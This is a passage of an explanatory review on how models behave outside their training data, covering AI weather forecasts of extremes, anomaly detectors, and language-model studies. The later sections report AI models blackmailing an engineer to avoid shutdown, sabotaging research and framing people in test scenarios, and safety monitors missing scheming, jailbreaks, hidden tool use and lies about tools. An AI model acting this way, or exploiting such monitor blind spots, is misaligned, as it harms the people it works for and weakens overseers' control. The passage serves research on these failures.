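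The networks still did worse than those trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks had too few strong storms to learn from. That explanation fits the Western Pacific, which supplied about half of the removed storms, better than the North Atlantic, which supplied about 9%.

Low pressure alone was not enough for this transfer. Every version of the training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but they did not help. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, whose strongest winds lie close to the centre. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive the storms of higher latitudes, where very low pressure often comes with modest winds. A network can apply what it learned in one place to another only if the same mechanism operates in both.

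Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a 2026 study of the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. The researchers attribute this to the models' training on similar events in other parts of the world, an effect they call "translocation".

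### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics model in all the places where a new heat, cold or wind record occurred. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the old record was exceeded. The researchers concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

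Two papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Both point out that the three AI models each give a single forecast, and that training on squared error makes this forecast an estimate of the average outcome. Such a forecast misses many extremes even if the model captures everything predictable. Suppose a day's departure from normal temperature is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both with mean zero and variance 1. The best forecast is the predictable part. It averages only 1.5 degrees on days that turn out 3 degrees above normal, and 2 degrees on days that turn out 4 degrees above normal. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme, even though the model is not extrapolating.

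Each run of a physics model follows one possible course of the weather, which may include an extreme. Comparing one such run with an average over possible outcomes, and only on days when a record was broken, therefore favours the physics model. A fairer test compares forecasts that each contain many possible outcomes, and includes the days when a forecast record did not happen.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, used such a test. They compared four AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts, over land in 2022. Records were the highest or lowest values for each place and calendar month since 1979. Their main score for heat is

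$$\int_{u}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where u is the old record, x is the temperature that occurred and F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z. The term in braces is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

If a forecast gives a 20% chance of beating the record by exactly one degree, its squared error is 0.64 when that happens and 0.04 when no record falls. If the record is beaten this way in 20% of cases and stands in the rest, the squared error averages 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast that gives such a record no chance.

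The table shows by how much the four AI systems improved on the physics ensemble.

| Threshold | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Cold record | 34–41% | 9–17% |
| Heat, two units beyond the record | 55–62% | 26–46% |

One unit is the typical year-to-year variation in that month's highest temperature. The last row rests on only 28 observations in which the temperature got that high, so it is weak evidence that AI models do especially well far beyond the record. Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms, because the physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often two days ahead. On the 28 observations, forecasts from Google's WeatherNext 2 were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's on an ordinary score for the whole forecast.

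The evidence from cold extremes is better. On observations two units beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2 had about half the error of the physics ensemble. Wind results were mixed, and one small AI model did worse than the physics ensemble at every threshold.

The ranking of the models can also depend on the reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. On temperature records, all three AI models had smaller errors than the physics model when the forecasts were checked against ERA5, but the physics model had the smallest errors when they were checked against the starting states of its own forecasts. On observed wind records, the physics model was better with either reference.

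*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used those starting states as the truth, and the AI models still did better on heat. In 2022, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble had forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%. Much of the physics ensemble's difficulty therefore came from its forecasts being too similar to each other, which forecasters already know how to correct. The corrected ensemble still did worse than the AI models on scores that count false alarms.

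The two studies found opposite errors in the physics ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast extreme heat too often, while Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast records too rarely. The studies used different reference data and thresholds. Both took the old records from ERA5, which puts the physics ensemble at a disadvantage because its climate differs slightly from ERA5's.

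These results do not contradict the experiment with the withheld storms. A new local record may resemble weather that the model has seen elsewhere, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones across the entire tropics from the training data. The record studies show that AI models can predict weather outside a place's historical range, but they do not test whether a model can go beyond everything in its training data.

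### Cyclones in recent seasons

Chalumeau and colleagues compared newer AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on 178 cyclones. FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that allowed a comparison. It also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures better.

However, the winds it forecast were too weak, at least for the first several days. The likely source is the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the winds of strong cyclones. Google DeepMind had further trained the model on ECMWF's operational data, in which cyclones are stronger, but the storms it forecast still resembled those in ERA5. More years of ERA5 would not fix such an error, since every year contains it. The relation between wind and pressure in the forecasts was nearly right, with a rank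 correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the operational data.

FGN gave the best position forecasts for 59% of the 2025 storms, GenCast (another Google DeepMind model) for 34%, and the physics ensemble for 7%. The physics ensemble's peak winds were closer to the operational data than those of either AI model.

FGN's success in predicting cyclone positions is compatible with the failure of the restricted FourCastNet, which did not involve storm paths. The usual training data also include many strong cyclones, so most storms in any season have close matches. The 2025 results are good evidence about the storms a model will usually have to forecast, but they provide little evidence about cyclones stronger than any in the record, which a warming climate makes more likely.

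### Producing the missing extremes

If the training data lack extreme events, one option is to generate them. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a diffusion model that continues a storm from its first hours of rain, and trained it on hourly rainfall over southeast Texas.

To test StormGen on unseen extremes, the researchers excluded from its training data the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. StormGen generated 32 versions of each excluded storm. For a typical storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. This share varied between storms but did not fall steadily with severity.

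For Harvey, the model generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rainfall. In the median one, 268 millimetres of rain fell on two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 millimetres in the reference data. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, so Tsao and colleagues advise against using it to estimate how often extremes occur until someone corrects this bias.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. The researchers instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. Also, the exclusion applied to combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data could still include long storms and intense storms separately.

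Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, use an AI model without relying on it to extrapolate accurately. They trained a network on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, and used it to study heat waves in France and the American Midwest. The network's own estimates of how often heat waves occur were inaccurate, even for those that happen roughly once a decade, but it was accurate enough to identify which of several simulations were heading towards a heat wave.

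The researchers therefore ran 400 PlaSim simulations side by side. At regular intervals, the network forecast how each one would develop. The researchers then copied the promising simulations, stopped the others and adjusted the probabilities to account for the copying. This gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years.

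The physics model produces the extremes in this method, so errors in the network mostly waste computing time rather than reduce accuracy. Lancelin and colleagues suggest adding the simulated extremes to the training data of AI models. They checked the method only against PlaSim, so the frequencies it gives for extremes are only as realistic as that model.

### What networks output far from their data

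FourCastNet returned to the range it knew, but other networks do the opposite. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so the network is made of linear pieces. Take any input and multiply it by a growing factor t. Each unit switches on or off only a limited number of times, so beyond some value of t nothing switches any more, and the score of each class k becomes a straight line:

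$$z_k(t) = a_k t + b_k, \qquad p_k(t) = \frac{e^{z_k(t)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(t)}}$$

The formula on the right turns the scores into probabilities. If one class has a larger slope a_k than all the others, its probability approaches 1 as t grows. With two classes whose slopes differ by 0.3 and whose intercepts are equal, the network gives the class with the larger slope a probability of 57% at t = 1, 95% at t = 10 and 99.99% at t = 30, although the input resembles the training data less and less.

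Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU classifier becomes highly confident when almost any input is scaled up far enough. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that the input must be scaled up further before this happens.

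In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found instead that predictions often drifted towards a constant as they made inputs less like the training data, for example by corrupting images more heavily. This constant was close to the one that minimises average training loss when the same prediction is made for every input. For squared error, that is the average label, and for cross-entropy, it is the frequency of each class.

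Their explanation is that the hidden layers have learned to respond to patterns in the training data. An input without those patterns produces weaker features, so the network's constant terms determine more of the output. A small calculation connects this with the result of Hein and colleagues. Suppose two classes are equally common and their scores differ by 6s, where s is the size of the features and equals 1 on a typical training image.

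| Feature size s | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.9994% |

Unusually large input values raise s, while unfamiliar content in inputs of normal size tends to lower it. Confidence that grows with the input is therefore the main risk when an input can take any value, as with the blood pressure of 1330 that the nurse typed by mistake. Image pixels have a maximum value, so the argument about growing inputs does not apply to them directly.

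Predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, but not when an unfamiliar input contains features that the network relies on. A classifier that uses water to recognise waterbirds would probably label a photograph of a boat on a lake as a waterbird, with high confidence.

A model that gives a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs is safe only if the average of its training data is a safe answer, and for rare events that average is close to "no event". If the sepsis model described earlier drifted toward its training average on an unfamiliar patient, it would report a risk of about 3%, however ill the patient was. The FourCastNet forecasts of Hurricane Lee were dangerous for a similar reason, although the networks did not return to a single constant and nobody has shown that they failed by the same mechanism.

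### Detecting anomalous inputs

Since a model's output may not reveal a problem, developers often add a detector that scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Most detectors use one of three signals.

The simplest detector uses **confidence** and flags an input if the highest class probability is low. It works when unfamiliar inputs produce weak features but fails when the network gives a wrong class a high probability.

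**Feature distance** measures how far the input's features, the values in one of the network's last layers, are from those of the training examples. The detector can use the Mahalanobis distance, as for the two blood pressure readings, or the distance to the nearest few training examples. It has to consider several variables together. Sun and colleagues' restricted training data had no tropical storm below 988 hPa, but low pressure was common at higher latitudes, so Hurricane Lee's pressure alone would not have looked unusual. Checking pressure, wind and latitude together might have shown that the storm was unusual.

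**Disagreement** between separately trained models is the third signal. Models trained on few examples similar to an input may make different predictions for it, and the previous sections used the same differences to estimate variance. Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. The five networks trained without strong storms all predicted that Lee would weaken, so their agreement would have reassured a forecaster.

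Whether models disagree also depends on how they were trained. Linear models that started from different random weights disagree about an input that varies along a direction absent from the training data. If they all started from zero, or were trained with a penalty on large weights, they give that direction no weight and agree.

Researchers compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the AUC used earlier for the chest X-ray networks. The curve plots the share of anomalous inputs the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random familiar one. If three anomalous inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiar ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomalous input scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the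 AUROC is 0.92.

A detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. If the scores of familiar and anomalous inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 has to flag about 20% of familiar inputs to catch 95% of anomalous ones. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, only about one alarm in 200 is real. With an AUROC of 0.88, the detector has to flag about half of all familiar inputs to catch the same share of anomalous ones.

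### How the training recipe changes the best detector

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested how much the choice of detector depends on how a network was trained. The study used 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in training method. It tested 21 detectors on eight sets of images that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Some of these images resembled ImageNet photographs, while others were handwritten digits or imitated the output of a broken camera.

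Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar images, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to about 76% accuracy, the level reached by the standard training method. Above that, the average AUROC for detection fell slightly as accuracy rose, so methods that raise accuracy need not improve detection.

Some modern methods, such as MixUp, train the network on blends of two images with blended labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong methods of this kind compress the features and narrow the range of class scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Performance dropped most for detectors that rely on confidence or on unusually large feature values.

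The pairing of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34%. The detector SCALE had the best average rank, about 5 out of 21, but its rank varied greatly between networks. SCALE and several other top detectors were at or near their best on the standard network, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors.

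The table compares three detectors by AUROC, averaged over the 56 networks and four types of unfamiliar image. The first column shows how well each detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network classified correctly, and the second from familiar ones it classified wrongly. The last shows how well each detector separates the network's correct answers from its mistakes on familiar images.

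| Detector | Unfamiliar vs correct | Unfamiliar vs wrong | Correct vs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

GRAM checks whether the patterns of activity in many layers fall within the ranges seen in training. It detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the network can classify familiar ones, but it does not detect ordinary mistakes. The network's confidence helps detect those mistakes, but it does not distinguish difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The better choice depends on whether the aim is to find images the network should not classify at all or any answer that may be wrong.

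For networks trained with modern methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or statistics of the features, or testing several detectors on the network in question. They did not test disagreement between models, and their main results cover a single architecture. All their test images also lacked a correct class, so rejecting them was the right response. A Category 5 storm does have a correct forecast, but a detector can only signal that forecasters should rely on another model.

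## Language models on unfamiliar tasks and prompts

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Part of its error therefore comes from this random choice. The rest recurs from one answer to the next, so asking again does not remove it.

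Hägele, Gema and colleagues use this distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI*, counting errors that repeat across attempts as bias and errors that differ between attempts as variance. Many people who work on AI safety worry that a powerful model will steadily pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The researchers asked whether failures might instead look like industrial accidents, with no consistent goal behind them.

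### Many answers from one model

Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers to every question. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one attempt to the next. They split the error with the KL decomposition, and found similar patterns with squared error and with the plain error rate. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that is variance:

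$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_{q}\text{variance on question } q}{\sum_{q}\text{error on question } q}$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its average answer to every question is exactly right.

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, gives a simple case. Automatic tests check the model's code, and each attempt passes or fails each test. If the model passes a test with probability a, its expected squared error on that test is 1 − a, which splits into

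$$1-a = \underbrace{(1-a)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The share of variance on a single test therefore equals the pass rate, a. With two tests, a model that always passes one and never passes the other has an average error of 0.5 and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test half of the time has the same average error but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

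This variance differs from the usual one, which measures the scatter among models trained on different samples. By the law of total variance, the bias in *The Hot Mess of AI* includes all the variance from the training sample and the initial weights, because the researchers did not retrain their models. It also includes any errors in the benchmark's answer key, because they assume no label noise.

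More training data reduces the variation among retrained models. To reduce the variation among one model's answers, a developer can average several answers or make the model always pick its most probable token. Neither method changes what the model has learned.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study covered reasoning models from the summer of 2025, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about safety.

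Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much a model wrote before answering, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench. The most consistent finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer reasoning, for every model and task. On one open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt.

Harder questions take longer to answer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up a clearly larger share of their error.

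On easy MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Larger models still made fewer errors on every group of questions.

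In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of several sizes to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then followed its own predictions for many steps. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, so greater size helped them aim for the right point more than it helped them reach it reliably.

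Averaging several answers lowered variance's share of the error. For o4-mini on GPQA, the researchers collected 320 answers per question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If variance made up 60% of a single answer's error, averaging 32 answers would remove 58% of the total error, and variance would make up less than 5% of what remained. A model that acts in the world often cannot average over several attempts, because the first attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

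### The dispute over "incoherence"

A critic on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a ratio of variance to error doesn't measure the size of either. A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure. The critic also argued that the paper's conclusions depend on mixing this technical meaning with the ordinary one, in which "incoherent" suggests a system that does not pursue any goal.

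The critic also thought the paper overstated the effect of size. On four of five groups of questions, the share of variance fell as Google's Gemma 3 models grew, and on the hardest group it rose only slightly. The imitation optimisers were also weak evidence about dangerous systems. The small ones failed because they lacked ability, so we can infer little from their bias about a capable model with the wrong aim.

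Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the relation between size and incoherence is complex, and that greater capability does not consistently make errors more coherent. In its revised summary, the team calls the relation inconsistent and describes the effect of length as its most robust finding. On the definition, he argued that low bias would be reassuring even in a model that sometimes misbehaves, because any unintended goal would differ from one run to the next.

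That argument depends on what happens within a run. Replying to the critic's post, another member of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The measure does not show whether the errors within a single run serve the same goal. A model could adopt a harmful goal in one run out of five and pursue it competently throughout that run, and most of its error would count as variance.

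The critic also wrote that the paper assumes away deceptive models, which behave well during tests and pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model consistently produces an unintended outcome, so its failures would count as bias. This is right for inputs on which the model acts on its hidden goal. But bias and variance describe the error on particular inputs, so a benchmark on which the model behaves well would reveal neither.

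Hägele and colleagues expect incoherence partly on theoretical grounds, because only a vanishing fraction of the systems that evolve step by step, as a language model's text does, act as optimisers of a fixed goal. The critic replied that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this supported the argument, because developers have to work for every such property. It is still unclear whether training teaches models to pursue goals reliably before or after it teaches them the right goals.

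Another forum critic doubted that the experiment on length supports its conclusion. Some wrong answers may look plausible only after a long chain of reasoning. Longer attempts at the same question would then reach a wider range of wrong answers because of the question, whatever the model. Suppose short and long attempts both choose the right option 40% of the time, but the wrong short attempts all choose option B, while the wrong long ones are spread evenly over B, C and D. Under squared error, variance makes up 40% of the error for the short attempts and 60% for the long ones.

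Causation could also run the other way, with models writing more when they are undecided. Deliberately changing the length of the reasoning is a better test, and Hägele and colleagues did this by raising the models' reasoning budgets, which allows them to reason for longer. Accuracy improved, and variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore does not seem to make errors more scattered by itself, but it is still a useful warning sign because developers can see which attempts ran unusually long.

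Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The number of written tokens may therefore become a less useful measure of how much work a model does.

Other kinds of coherence need not follow the same pattern. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' probability estimates are consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives a 30% chance of rain, and an 80% chance of a flight delay with rain and 10% without, should give a 31% overall chance of a delay. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, at roughly 400 and 500 tokens per answer, and within each model, reasoning length was at most weakly related to consistency.

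It is also unclear why errors scatter. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that models on long tasks often lose track of important information they read early on, and in other cases never look for it or weigh it wrongly. As a test, the post proposes repeating the information just before the decision, which should correct the model only if it had lost track. Nobody has reported the result of this test on the failures that Hägele and colleagues collected.

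### Teaching behaviour that carries over

Repeated sampling shows how a model fails, but preventing the failure depends on what its training examples cover. Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far this training carries over to new situations, using fictional scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do harm. In one, the model learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer.

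Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in a test where they acted on their own with tools. Almost all of their training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues think that in such unfamiliar settings a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about AIs that turn against people. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

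The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each of several kinds of additional training, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
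| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, so the examples look very different from the test. Training on them reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like examples. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In a final step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

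The models differed more on separate automated audits that cover many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on audits outside those scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. After training on scenarios like the test, a model's test results were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in other situations. The model may have learned to recognise a type of scenario, much as an image classifier learns to recognise a background, though Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

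The researchers also reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on text about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs that behave well. None of these documents targeted the test scenarios. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

Even superficial variety in the training data helped. Kutasov and colleagues took training chats with harmful requests and added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied background instructions, without changing the users' requests. Models trained on the modified chats improved slightly but significantly faster on the tests.

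All these experiments used Anthropic's own tests and models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues do not know exactly why the documents and stories work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to fix ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, these tests covered only the problems the agents had set out to fix, so the results do not show whether the training prevents other kinds of misbehaviour.

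Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose ordinary method of showing the model correct behaviour in similar situations also generalised poorly. The methods that did generalise required careful work on the reasons given in the examples.

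### Classifiers that look for misbehaviour

Developers also use separate classifiers to flag unsafe conversations with a model. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how well these classifiers recognise kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data. Commercial classifiers have been trained on too many examples for a fair test, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure.

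The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that a 9-billion-parameter classifier caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. In the last column, the score also includes two measures of how unusual the conversation is. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal features from those of the training data. The other is perplexity, which is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability.

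| Kind of misbehaviour | Classifier alone | With both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

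The average over the seven unfamiliar kinds rises from 31% to 39%. Feng and colleagues' averages, 39% and 46%, include the familiar kind. The failures with tools resemble shortcut learning. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and appeared in conversations labelled safe, so the classifier treated conversations with tool calls as safe even when the model lied about the result.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether more varied training data would help by adding the held-out kinds of failure one at a time. This sometimes improved detection of the others. Much of the improvement could come from similarity between particular kinds, since training on examples of one sort of lying about tools improves detection of the other.

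To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers compared two ways of using the other six kinds to detect the seventh. In the first, they trained six classifiers, each with one kind added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. In the second, they trained a single classifier with all six kinds added. The single classifier was much better at detecting hidden tool use and scheming, but the two methods did about equally well on most other kinds. The researchers concluded that variety helps with some unfamiliar failures and that developers should not rely on it alone.

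The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six classifiers may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single classifier is limited to 1%.

A few examples can greatly reduce false alarms on text in an unfamiliar language. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier that used the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data that define what is normal, it flagged 7.6% and caught as much misbehaviour as before.

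### Which failures are bias

Only Hägele and colleagues measured bias and variance directly, and they treated variance as the scatter among one model's answers. Their results don't show how much a model's repeated mistakes would change if it were retrained on another sample of data.

The misbehaviour rates that Kutasov and colleagues report cannot be split into bias and variance in the same way without the rate for each scenario. If a model misbehaves in 22% of attempts at every scenario, its squared bias is 0.05 and its variance is 0.17, so its error-incoherence is 78%. At a rate of 1%, it is 99%. On the assumption of equal rates across scenarios, training nearly eliminated the failures but made the remaining ones more incoherent. Yet a failure counted as variance is not necessarily an accident, since the models that chose blackmail often gave a clear reason for it, such as that a shutdown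 would prevent them from serving their assigned goal.

The poor audit results look more like bias in the usual sense than variance. Almost tripling the number of test-like examples brought the rate on the test down to about 1%, but the model still did worse on the audits than one trained on far fewer examples of advice. If the main problem had been variance from a limited sample, more data of the same kind would have helped more. Lindsey's remark about narrow contexts fits this reading, but it comes without a measurement of bias or variance.

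The evidence for bias in the classifiers is indirect. Feng and colleagues trained ensembles of five classifiers and used the highest of the five scores to decide whether to flag a conversation. The ensembles caught 29% of the unfamiliar failures on average, slightly less than a single classifier, because their members gave nearly the same scores. The members' shared errors could come from bias or from variance due to their common training set. The effect of more varied training data cannot be attributed to bias or variance specifically either, because adding new kinds of failure changes both the coverage and the number of examples.

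Researchers could separate bias from variance with relatively little compute, because the smallest of these classifiers has only 1.5 billion parameters. They could split the 85,000 conversations in half, as Yang and colleagues did with photographs, train a classifier on each half, and compare the two on the unfamiliar failures.
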